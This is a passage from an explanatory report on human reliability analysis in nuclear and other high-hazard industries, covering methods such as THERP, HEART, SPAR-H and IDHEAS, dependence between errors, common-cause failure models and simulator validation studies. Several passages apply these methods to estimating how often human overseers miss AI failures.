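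The analyst then adjusts the rates for performance shaping factors, conditions such as stress, available time or training that make errors more or less likely. Unless otherwise noted, the handbook's rates assume normal operation, an ideal level of stress, and qualified staff with at least six months in the job. The first two assumptions don't hold in an emergency. For experienced operators under extreme stress, the handbook multiplies the error rate for step-by-step tasks by five and replaces the rate for diagnosis with a fixed error probability of 0.25. The analyst also allows for dependence, the degree to which one error makes another more likely.

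Finally, the analyst enters the errors in an event tree, a diagram that splits into success and failure at each step. Bell and Swain's tree for work outside the control room has four possible errors. The control room might forget to order the work, and the operator who goes out might forget any of three jobs. If, for illustration, the first error has a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.003, then

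P(everything done) = 0.99 × 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.997 ≈ 0.981

The chance of at least one error is 1.9%, and the forgotten order accounts for about half of it. Small error rates add up quickly in longer jobs. If each of the 27 control-room errors had a probability of 0.003, operators would make at least one of them about 8% of the time.

These totals count every error as a failure, even one that a colleague would soon notice. Analysts usually account for the chance of recovery later, and only where the initial total is high enough to matter.

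Engineers then put the result into a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a reactor loses cooling only when an automatic valve sticks and the operator also fails to open it by hand, they multiply the two probabilities. This treats the operator's error like the failure of another component.

THERP works best for people who follow written procedures. It leaves out sabotage and rarely considers actions that no procedure calls for. An analyst may estimate the chance that someone turns the wrong switch without working out which switch it would be or what would happen next. Bell and Swain also say there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making.

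The handbook estimates the chance of a diagnosis error mostly from the time since alarms announced the event. For a single event, the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed it correctly is 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. These figures can't be used for a failure that sets off no alarm.

### HEART: a few large multipliers

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, is quicker because the analyst doesn't have to estimate dozens of small errors. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine general types, each with its own base rate, and then chooses from 38 conditions that make errors more likely:

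error probability = base rate × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

M is the largest effect a condition can have, and A is the share of that effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. M is 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 11 for too little time to detect and correct errors.

Suppose an operator follows a procedure with some checking, a task with a base error rate of 0.003. The analyst judges that the time shortage applies at 40% of its full strength and unfamiliarity at 25%. Each condition then multiplies the error rate by 5, so the error probability is 0.003 × 5 × 5 = 0.075. An analyst who applied both conditions at full strength would get 0.56 for the same task, and nearly all of the difference comes from judging how strongly each condition applies, which can't be looked up in a table.

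The calculated probability of error can exceed 1. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives the example of a complex task with a base error rate of 0.16. Maximum time pressure multiplies that rate by 11, giving 1.76, which analysts treat as certain failure.

HEART gives a base error rate of only 0.00002 for responding to a command with the help of an automated system that interprets the situation accurately. This rate doesn't suit people who oversee AI, although the task looks similar to theirs, because it assumes the system is accurate, and an overseer is there for the times when the system is wrong.

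Thirty years after Williams introduced HEART, Bell and Williams (2016) checked its multipliers against newer research. For *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, they went through about 25,000 papers and other sources. Only 180 papers had usable error counts, suitable participants and at least ten people in each condition. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised the multipliers of the other six and added two conditions.

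| Condition | Original multiplier | Multiplier after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 11 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Distraction or interruption | – | up to 4 |
| Time of day (worst at about 3 AM) | – | 2.4 |
| Each unnecessary extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Bell and Williams kept a multiplier unchanged if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to contradict it, so an unchanged multiplier hasn't necessarily been confirmed. Williams's own company paid for part of the review, which is a possible conflict of interest.

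The evidence for some of the changes is thin. The new figure for extra team members rests partly on one study of driving tests, in which learners failed more often when another learner was in the car. The figure for stress comes from a few studies in which people made 1.02 to 2.2 times as many errors. The highest figure comes from comparing more anxious people with less anxious ones, so it may reflect differences between people rather than the effect of a frightening event. Bell and Williams say that stress may deserve a higher multiplier, but that the research doesn't show how much higher.

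### SPAR-H: eight factors and a correction

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a simpler method called SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis. Its 2005 manual divides work into diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong and what to do about it, and action, which means doing it. Diagnosis has a base error probability of 0.01 and action 0.001. The analyst then rates eight factors, each with a fixed set of levels. For diagnosis in a running plant, the multipliers range as follows:

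| Factor | Worst multiplier | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 (barely adequate) | 0.01 |
| Stress | 5 (extreme) | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 (high) | 0.1 |
| Experience and training | 10 (low) | 0.5 |
| Procedures | 50 (none available) | 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | 50 (missing or misleading) | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | 5 (degraded) | 1 |
| Work processes | 2 (poor) | 0.8 |

If there is too little time to make the diagnosis, or the operator is unfit to work, the error probability is 1. For most factors, the highest multiplier is the same for actions as for diagnosis, but low experience multiplies the error probability by 3 instead of 10, and poor work processes by 5 instead of 2.

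A single bad condition can dominate the estimate. On the SPAR-H scale, a misleading display, such as the valve light at Three Mile Island, raises the estimated probability of a diagnostic error from 0.01 to 0.5.

Now suppose that the displays are sound but the crew has barely adequate time, is under extreme stress and faces a highly complex problem. Plain multiplication gives

0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5

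No probability can be greater than 1. When three or more factors are worse than normal, the manual therefore requires a correction, in which M is the product of all the multipliers:

error probability = (base rate × M) ÷ [base rate × (M − 1) + 1]

Here M is 250, so the result is 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 0.72. The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means one failure for every 99 successes. Multiplying the odds by 250 gives 250 failures for every 99 successes, which is a failure rate of about 72%.

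A crew in this condition adds little protection. If an automatic system fails once in 1,000 demands and the crew is its only backup, a crew at the base error rate would reduce the combined failure rate to 1 in 100,000, while a crew with a 0.72 chance of error would reduce it only to about 1 in 1,400.

Because the correction applies only when there are three or more bad factors, adding a third can lower the estimated chance of error. A crew with barely adequate time and little experience gets 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which means certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. An analyst who used the correction formula in every case would avoid this, and would get 0.50 without high stress and 0.67 with it.

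The factors also overlap. A short deadline causes stress, and a complex problem takes longer to solve. In the example above, if the crew were stressed only because time was short, an analyst might decide that the time factor already covered the stress. That would leave two bad factors and lower the estimate from 0.72 to 0.5.

### Starting from the situation

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all start with a normal error rate and adjust it. Some later methods start from how people perceive and decide, or from the circumstances that lead sensible people to make mistakes.

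Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, or CREAM (1998), starts with the working conditions. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine of them, including the available time and the number of goals a person has to pursue at once. The balance of helpful and harmful conditions then indicates how much control people are likely to have over what they do. The levels range from planning ahead to "scrambled" control, in which a person's next action is close to random. Each level has a range of error probabilities, which for scrambled control runs from 0.1 to 1. That range is too wide to be much use in a detailed calculation, but it fairly reflects how little anyone can predict about a person in that state.

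The NRC developed A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) in the 1990s, based on the idea that serious errors usually make sense to the people who commit them. Analysts look for ways an accident could differ from the one the crew has trained for, and for an "error-forcing context" that would make a wrong action seem right. The valve light at Three Mile Island helped create such a context. Experts then estimate how likely each context is and how often crews would fail in it.

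Suppose such a context arises in one accident in 50, and half of all crews fail when it does. It then adds 0.01 to the overall error probability, the same as SPAR-H's base rate for diagnosis. But a flat rate of 0.01 would not show that these failures all occur in the same circumstances, where a second crew with the same training and displays would probably fail too. ATHEANA's drawback is that it has no table of base rates, so its numbers depend on which experts the analysts consult and on whether anyone thinks of the right scenario.

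The NRC's newer approach is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021), in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, set out its general form. It divides human work into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. The same three researchers then developed a version for assessing particular events and plant conditions, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe. It separates running out of time from every other way to fail:

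error probability = 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc)

Pt is the probability that the job takes longer than the time available, and Pc is the probability that people get it wrong even with enough time. Suppose a diagnosis takes 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the crew has 25 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, Pt is about 0.16, even though the average leaves 5 minutes to spare. If Pc is 0.05, the total probability of failure is about 0.20, most of it from running out of time.

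In a surge of AI failures, a queue would raise Pt, and reviewers who hurried to clear it would raise Pc.

IDHEAS-ECA also combines many conditions by adding their effects instead of multiplying them. Each condition has a weight, w, and the total multiplier is

1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …

If SPAR-H's multipliers of 10, 5 and 5 were combined in this way, the total would be 18 instead of 250, and the error probability would be 0.18 instead of 0.72. The choice of rule alone can therefore change an estimate fourfold. IDHEAS-ECA itself would not give 0.18, because it has its own weights and handles time separately.

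The evidence from AI oversight doesn't clearly support either rule. In Swaroop and colleagues' study using alien puzzles, combining two conditions increased people's reliance on the AI no more than either condition alone, so even adding their effects would have overestimated the harm.

### Which methods analysts use now

High-hazard industries have no single standard method for estimating the chance of human error. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a report for Britain's safety regulator, found many methods and noted that some industries had developed their own. HEART has spread beyond nuclear power to healthcare, aviation and offshore engineering, and the rail industry has its own version. THERP was still the best-known method 50 years after Swain began work on it.

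Boring and Blackman describe SPAR-H as widespread among both industry and regulators in the United States. The NRC has also issued a step-by-step SPAR-H guide for its risk analysts to use when they assess a particular event or plant condition. IDHEAS-ECA is a newer method for the same purpose, but it is unclear how far it has replaced SPAR-H in routine work. Two official estimates of the same kind of error may therefore come from different methods, and a reader needs to know which method produced each one before comparing them.

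### Where the numbers come from

Ideally, every error rate would come from plant records. Plants report serious errors, but they seldom record how many times people did the same task correctly, and without that count nobody can calculate a rate. There may also be no records of the task because no crew has ever had to do it in a real situation.

The THERP handbook therefore took most of its error rates from tasks outside nuclear plants that made similar demands on people, according to Bell and Swain. This is reasonable for simple actions such as operating a switch, which is much the same in a factory as in a reactor control room, but it is harder to defend for diagnosing an accident. Bell and Swain advised analysts to use better data if they could find any, and acknowledged that nobody had strictly validated the models.

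Analysts fill many of the remaining gaps with expert judgment. Specialists may estimate a probability directly, as in ATHEANA, or rank tasks by how error-prone they are so that analysts can convert the ranking into error rates. Some numbers that look like measurements also depend on judgment. For example, Bell and Williams looked at how the published results for each condition clustered, and then estimated the worst case.

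IDHEAS has a broader research base. NRC staff derived data for the method from an extensive review of published research on human performance and error. As in other laboratory work, though, few participants in these studies were trained operators who faced a real danger.

Simulators come closer to the real task because trained crews deal with a realistic accident while researchers count both errors and opportunities for error. The NRC was already planning to collect such data in 1983, and it now has a database, SACADA, that records how operators perform in simulator training. But simulator time is expensive, and rare errors need many trials. If 20 crews all handled a scenario correctly, their true error rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show, with the same confidence, that a rate is below SPAR-H's base rate of 0.001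 for actions. An estimate of 0.72 is much easier to test, because about 14 of the 20 crews would fail if it were right.

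## How do those industries allow for failures that occur together?

Analysts in high-hazard industries allow for joint failures in two main ways. They raise the estimated chance of a second human error once a first has happened, and they include events in the risk model that disable several machines at once, such as a batch of bad fuel.

These adjustments can matter more than the basic error rates. If two people each miss 1% of failures, the standard method for nuclear plants can estimate that both miss anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, depending on the adjustment. The adjustments for people rest mostly on expert judgment, and none is based on people overseeing AI.

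### Five levels of dependence

THERP, the nuclear industry's step-by-step method, has five levels of dependence between two errors. In the table, p is the chance of each error on its own.

| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | Both errors, if p = 0.1 | Both errors, if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0145 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
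| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.055 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Under high dependence, the second person fails at least half the time once the first has failed, however skilled they are. If training cut each person's error rate from 10% to 1%, their joint error rate would therefore fall only about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold under zero dependence.

The formulas in effect fix the error correlation (ρ) at 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 or 1. Some measured values fall in the wide gap between moderate (0.14) and high (0.5) dependence. For example, the medical trainees who judged chest scans without AI had a ρ of about 0.36. With p = 0.1, both people would err 4.2% of the time at that correlation, compared with 2.3% under moderate dependence and 5.5% under high dependence. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also object that THERP's levels don't cover the range of possible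 dependence consistently.

The formulas also can't represent a first error that makes the second less likely, as can happen when the first sets off an alarm and everyone becomes more careful.

### How analysts choose a level

Analysts consider whether the same people do two tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether people rely on the same cues for both. In SPAR-H's table of these factors, two errors by the same crew, close together in time and in the same place, are completely dependent. Two errors by different crews, close together in time, are moderately dependent.

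It isn't obvious whether two overseers who sit side by side and review the same AI output count as one crew or two. The second overseer adds no protection if they count as one, but if they count as two and each misses 10% of failures, only 2.3% of failures get past both.

*P-203*, a training course for the NRC (Boring and Gertman, 2016), explains that stress may make every error more likely without making the errors dependent on each other. Stress creates dependence when it changes how people work together. For instance, if operators who would normally decide for themselves start to defer to the shift supervisor, they will all share any mistake the supervisor makes.

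A sample calculation in the course shows how much the choice can matter. Operators must isolate part of a reactor's cooling system, which they can do by closing either of two valves. The chance that they fail to close one valve is 0.01, but the chance that they then also fail to close the other is 0.5, close to the result for high dependence. The probability that both valves stay open is therefore 0.005. Two possible errors in responding to the alarm add 0.001 each, for a total of 0.007. If the valve errors were independent, the total would be about 0.002. Assuming dependence more than triples the estimate, whereas doubling the chance of either alarm error would raise it by a seventh.

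Specialists disagree about how often to assume that human errors are dependent. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* argues that analysts should seldom need to adjust for dependence and offers guidance against overusing the adjustment. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional approaches that treat all the human errors in an accident scenario as fully dependent unless the analyst can justify otherwise. A plant's risk model may then contain tens of thousands of combinations of errors to review.

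THERP's levels were designed for steps within a single job. Later methods apply them to separate jobs, and most still use the same formulas. Applying the levels to two people who review an AI system would extend them further.

### How often a checker misses someone else's error

The THERP handbook also gives error rates for people who check a colleague's work during normal operation:

| Kind of check | Chance that the checker misses the error |
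|---|---|
| Routine check with a written list | 0.1 |
| Routine check without a written list | 0.2 |
| One-off check with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by a partner in a two-person team, or by a second checker | 0.5 |
| Check of equipment that the checker's own safety depends on | 0.001 |

Analysts multiply the chance of the original error by the chance that the checker misses it. If an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position 3 times in 1,000 and a checker using a list misses one error in ten, the valve stays in the wrong position 3 times in 10,000. A second checker only halves that estimate, and the handbook allows no further reduction for a third.

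The 0.5 figure for a partner or second checker already allows for dependence, so an analyst who started from 0.5 and then applied one of the five levels would count dependence twice.

A checker who takes a measurement misses far fewer errors than one who watches a partner work, according to the handbook's estimates. This fits the software research on using different methods, but because the figures are estimates, they don't independently confirm it.

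These rates are probably too optimistic for overseers of AI. In the experiments described earlier, programmers failed to notice about 55% of silent defects, and technology workers accepted 46% of a web-browsing agent's wrong answers. A planner who used the handbook's figure of 0.1 could therefore underestimate the misses about fivefold. A checker in a power plant often already knows the right result, such as an open valve, but an overseer may have to work out the right answer before recognising a wrong one.

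### A second and third emergency

The handbook has another table for abnormal events that occur close together. It estimates the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed each event correctly, by the number of minutes since the alarms:

| Minutes available | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
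| 40 | Below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 50 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.001 |

The crew diagnoses each additional event ten minutes later than the one before, as if it could think about only one at a time. After 20 minutes, a crew has a 99% chance of understanding the first event but no chance of understanding the third, a difference that an average of the three would hide.

The table stops at three events. If the pattern continued, a crew would need 100 minutes to have a 90% chance of diagnosing the tenth event. The estimates come from expert judgment, not from timing crews in real emergencies, and they apply to events that trigger alarms.

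They also suit failures that each need a separate diagnosis, not a surge like the one during the San Francisco blackout, when one explanation covered most of the requests.

### How the first error changes the second

To explain why the second error has become more likely, which a label such as "high dependence" doesn't do, analysts using the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, examine how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next task. The first failure may put the plant in a state that is harder to control, use up time or staff that the next task needs, or leave people with a false idea of what is wrong.

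The analyst then recalculates the probability of the second error for those circumstances. In the earlier IDHEAS example, the crew had five minutes to spare on average, a 16% chance of running out of time and a 20% chance of failure overall. If a previous mistake used up those five minutes, the chance of running out of time would rise to 50% and the overall chance of failure to about 53%. If the mistake also left the crew with a wrong explanation that raised their chance of a thinking error from 5% to 30%, the overall chance of failure would be 65%.

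This calculation shows what might help. Extra time would address the first problem, and a newcomer who questions the explanation might address the second. The drawback is that analysts must replace one broad judgment with several narrower ones about how much each circumstance changes.

The guidance for this approach, called IDHEAS-DEP, dates from 2021. It draws on behavioural and cognitive science, and the NRC presents it as an expansion of earlier models that rated how much two errors had in common. It includes worksheets and two full examples, and analysts can use it with other methods. In its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), the NRC asked for public comments on the guidance by 26 January 2026.

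Some researchers model a whole network of causes. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, built three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that attach probabilities to links between causes and effects. In such a network, one cause such as a heavy workload can raise the chance of several errors at once, and the analyst doesn't have to pick a level of dependence for each pair of errors. Levine took the probabilities from simulator training, expert knowledge and published research.

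### Shared causes in equipment

Engineers had to deal with joint equipment failures too. A plant may have two emergency pumps so one can take over if the other breaks. But the same flood, design fault or batch of bad fuel could stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The simplest model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975, uses a beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, then

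P(both fail) = β × Q + [(1 − β) × Q]²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate breakdowns that happen at the same time by chance. Suppose each pump fails on 1% of demands and β is 0.1. Shared causes then stop both pumps on 10 in 10,000 demands, and separate breakdowns add about 0.8 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the pumps were independent. A third pump would reduce the total only to 10 in 10,000, because the shared causes would stop it too.

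The model is too pessimistic when shared causes disable only some of the components. The alpha-factor model therefore records how many fail each time. For a group of m components, α₁ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, α₂ the fraction that involve exactly two, and so on. The chance that a shared cause disables all of them is

P(all fail from a shared cause) = Q × m × αₘ ÷ (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

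This version of the formula applies when engineers test all the components at the same time.

Suppose a plant's records contain 100 failure events in a group of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 of them, two failed in 3, and all three failed in 2, which makes 107 individual pump failures (95 + 6 + 6). If each pump fails on 1% of demands, the formula gives 0.01 × 3 × 0.02 ÷ 1.07, so a shared cause stops all three on about 6 in 10,000 demands. Of the 107 pump failures, 12 happened in events where more than one pump failed, so β is 12 ÷ 107, or 0.11. With that β, the beta-factor model gives about 11 in 10,000, about twice as high.

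People are often involved when equipment fails from a shared cause. A technician who misunderstands a procedure may set three backup sensors to the same wrong value. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019), a conference paper on safety systems in process plants, argues that a plant that ignores such errors is very unlikely to achieve the intended hundredfold or thousandfold reduction in risk. The paper comes from a consultancy with a commercial interest in the problem, but its reasoning applies to any set of backups that one person maintains.

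### From pumps to people

Common-cause models suit equipment because plants have groups of nearly identical parts that engineers test repeatedly. The engineers can count how often one, two or three parts fail at once and combine records from many plants. No comparable records exist for people who oversee AI, and a β measured on pumps can't be used to estimate how often two reviewers overlook the same failure.

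Unlike pumps, reviewers may also check less carefully when they know a colleague shares the task, so adding a reviewer can change everyone's error rate, which the models treat as fixed. People can also correct each other. A reviewer who suspects that a display is wrong may warn the rest of the team before anyone else relies on it.

A single β also can't reflect differences in difficulty, so a β averaged over ordinary work could be too low for an incident in which most failures are subtle.

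The model does describe a shared blind spot well, because the blind spot makes the whole team fail together, just as bad fuel makes both pumps fail. In the earlier example, the blind spot caused about a third of each reviewer's misses, so β would be about 0.32.

Thornsbury and colleagues describe a method that uses the structure of common-cause analysis without its failure counts. It comes from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, which published the final version in 2025. Analysts group operator actions that serve the same safety function and write a short account of how one mistake could make the whole group fail. For example, a crew might not realise in time that the seals on the main coolant pumps are losing their cooling. The analysts add that mistake to the fault tree as a separate event. They have reason to put two actions in different groups if the crew changes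 between them, the actions have separate goals, or a success occurs in between.

To estimate the probability of the shared mistake, analysts can take the lowest of the individual probabilities for errors of thinking, provided these differ by no more than about a factor of ten. If the probabilities for three actions are 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.002. If the errors were independent, all three would occur together only once in ten million attempts. Three errors can't occur together more often than the rarest of them, so 0.002 is the highest possible value, and using it assumes that the errors of thinking are completely dependent.

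Reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method but wanted better documentation of how analysts identify the groups. This matters because the method can only include shared mistakes that someone thinks of.

### A floor for everything nobody thought of

If an accident requires four independent human errors, each with a probability of 0.01, multiplying them gives a joint probability of one in 100 million. Few analysts would believe that number, because some overlooked event could easily cause all four actions to fail more often than that. Analysts therefore set a minimum value, or floor, for the joint probability of several human errors.

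The US standard for nuclear risk assessments requires analysts to set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors, but guidance differs on what it should be. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice suggests not going below about 1 in 100,000, because unmodelled events such as an operator's heart attack are hard to rule out. EPRI's 2010 guidance allows 1 in a million when dependence between the errors is very low. NRC staff have asked plants that go below 1 in 100,000 to justify doing so.

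A high floor on the probability of joint failure can distort a risk assessment. If most accident scenarios are assigned the floor value, changing it tenfold changes the total risk almost tenfold, and improvements in training no longer affect the result. But a low floor lets analysts claim human reliability that nobody could ever test. Neither value comes from counting joint failures, so evidence can't settle which to use.

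EPRI's new method includes the floor as another event in the fault tree, attached to almost every human action after an accident begins. It also accounts for the crew concentrating on the wrong problem, a mistake that could defeat any combination of actions. Where other causes are estimated to be negligible, Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 5 in 10,000 for this mistake if the crew has less than an hour, and 5 in 100,000 if it has longer. The probability is lower with more time because extra staff would arrive and could redirect the crew. The probability for less than an hour is 50 times the NRC's suggested floor.

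For a team that oversees AI, a floor of 1 in 100,000 would prevent only extreme overconfidence. Five independent reviewers who each miss 10% of failures would all miss the same failure 1 time in 100,000, so adding a sixth would not let a planner claim a lower rate. But with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, all five would miss about 800 in 100,000. A planner who assumed independence would still estimate 1 in 100,000, and the floor would allow that estimate.

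## How well do human-error estimates match what operators do?

In a British test published in 1997, 72% of human-error estimates were within a factor of ten of the known error rate. But in later tests with nuclear control-room crews, different analysts' error probabilities for the same task differed by up to a factor of 100, and many analysts underestimated the chance of error on the hardest tasks. None of these tests involved people overseeing AI.

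### Thirty known error rates

Barry Kirwan, Richard Kennedy and Sally Taylor-Adams ran the 1997 test on tasks whose error rates were known. They compared THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker method Kirwan had developed for nuclear fuel reprocessing. Ten analysts used each method to estimate 30 error rates. Across all three methods, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate and 38% were within a factor of three. No method was clearly better than the others.

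Being within a factor of ten in either direction is a lenient standard. If the true rate is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a success, so someone who wrote 0.01 for all 30 tasks might also score well. Better evidence for the methods is that, for 23 of the 30 analysts, estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, which could not happen if an analyst gave every task the same estimate.

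Risk assessments also combine several estimates. If an accident requires four human errors and each estimate has a 72% chance of being within a factor of ten, all four will be that close only about 27% of the time, assuming the analysts' mistakes are independent.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

Earlier benchmarks tended to compare methods for estimating human error with each other, as *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* points out. Such comparisons show whether analysts agree, but analysts who agree may all be wrong. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) instead compares predictions with what licensed crews did in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway.

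Fourteen crews each faced an easier and a harder version of two emergencies. In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. The crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the harder version, radiation readings that would have pointed to the leak had failed.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew had to switch to "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor's cooling system and pumping in cold water. In the harder version, the water-level readings for two of the three generators were wrong. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews had usable results for this emergency.

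| Task | Crews that failed, easier version | Crews that failed, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| After missing that deadline, start it before core damage | No crew missed the deadline | 0 of 7 |

Some crews watched the faulty water-level readings but were too absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply to question them. As at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, a misleading reading hid the problem while the operators were busy.

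Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 tasks, using THERP, HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM, ATHEANA and other methods. The crews didn't know which emergencies to expect, and the staff who scored their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

The estimates varied widely, even though every team had the same detailed description of each task. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, they differed by up to about a hundredfold for the burst tube and tenfold or slightly more for the lost water supply.

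Many estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. Most analysts recognized that the harder version was difficult and gave crews more than a 10% chance of missing its first bleed-and-feed deadline. But if the true rate had been 10%, seven or more of the ten crews would have missed the deadline in only about one in 100,000 such experiments.

Some analysts underestimated the difficulty because they assumed crews would diagnose the problem correctly once they opened the emergency procedures. Others identified the conditions that would cause trouble but didn't raise their error estimates to account for them.

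No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. The same method could produce one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another. This is a problem for regulators, who often assume that a particular method is cautious enough to use as a first screen.

### After the first mistake

The seven crews that missed the first bleed-and-feed deadline also provide a rare test of dependence between errors. Most analysts used THERP's dependence levels to estimate how likely such a crew was to miss the second deadline too, and their estimates were too high.

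Under high dependence, a crew that has failed once has at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven crews recovering would be less than 1%. Moderate dependence is harder to rule out, because that chance would then be up to about a third.

NRC suggests that analysts pay too much attention to fixed features, such as whether the same crew does both tasks, and too little to new information that arrives between the tasks. A crew that has misread a situation may correct itself when the situation changes visibly. This is a reason to be cautious about the dependence levels, but the evidence comes from seven crews in one emergency, and a crew whose displays kept hiding the problem might not recover.

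### Same method, different analysts

SPAR-H was the only method that more than one team used at Halden, so it was hard to tell whether disagreements came from the methods or the analysts. A follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, assigned at least two teams to each method. It was meant to confirm and expand on the Halden findings, as Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) explain in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*.

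Four crews faced three emergencies in an American plant's training simulator. Nine teams of analysts used four methods to predict how the crews would do on five tasks, and the researchers obtained crew results for four of the tasks. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

The teams still disagreed substantially, but less than at Halden. In most cases, their estimates fell as the tasks became easier. Teams that used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, agreed more closely than those that used SPAR-H.

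The NRC found several cases in which teams using the same method reached similar estimates for different reasons. One team might attribute most of the risk to a wrong diagnosis, while another attributed it to mistakes in carrying out the response. The first analysis might lead a plant to improve its displays, and the second to simplify its controls.

It is unclear why the estimates were closer together than at Halden. Some analysts had taken part in both studies, and most knew the Halden results. The analysts valued the plant visit, but they drew different conclusions from their interviews with the trainers, which added to the disagreement.

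### Why a few crews can't confirm a small number

Neither study was large enough to check the low error probabilities that risk assessments often rely on. Confirming that an error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and these studies had at most 14 crews for any task.

When none of the 14 crews failed, the Halden researchers calculated that the error rate could plausibly be from 0.0001 to 0.13. Two analysts' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand and both be consistent with the results. Four crews provide even less evidence, because if one crew in ten fails a task, a group of four will have no failures about two-thirds of the time.

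The researchers partly got around this by also ranking tasks according to how much crews struggled with them, even when every crew succeeded. This ranking can show that an analyst put the tasks in the wrong order, but not whether the error rate for an easy task is 0.01 or 0.0001.

Failure in a simulator is also not quite the same as failure in a plant. Researchers in the US study sometimes set a stricter standard than a normal risk assessment would, to see clearly whether a crew had succeeded. Simulator crews expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will be hurt. They may be more alert than a crew on an uneventful night shift but less frightened than one in a real accident, so the error rate in a simulator could be too high or too low.

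### What larger databases can add

The NRC's SACADA database and a similar Korean system, HuREX, hold records from routine training, which can provide many more observations than a single experiment. If 60 crews each read a certain type of gauge 50 times during a year of training, they would supply the necessary 3,000 trials.

This works best for small steps that recur in many exercises. A crew may practise a particular rare emergency only once, and a second attempt would no longer be a surprise. If 60 crews all handled that emergency correctly, the data would show only that the error rate was probably below 5%. Larger databases can therefore make THERP-style base rates for simple actions more reliable, but they help much less with estimating errors in diagnosing unfamiliar accidents, where the Halden analysts made some of their largest mistakes.

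The NRC also sees potential in combining results from several simulator studies. To do this, researchers must decide which tasks are similar enough to group together. If they pool readings from clear and misleading displays, the average may be wrong for both.

The Halden results also influenced the methods themselves. The NRC and EPRI were developing IDHEAS partly to reduce the disagreement between analysts.

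### Objections to the estimates, and the replies

Critics object that the estimates look more precise than they are. An analyst using SPAR-H can arrive at a figure like the 0.72 in the earlier example, but another analyst might get a very different number for the same task. Defenders reply that a risk assessment with uncertain numbers is still useful if it ranks a plant's weaknesses correctly.

The simulator studies only partly support this reply. Many of the individual analyses at Halden ranked the tasks in the wrong order, and some assigned error probabilities less than ten times apart to tasks of very different difficulty, but the US teams did better.

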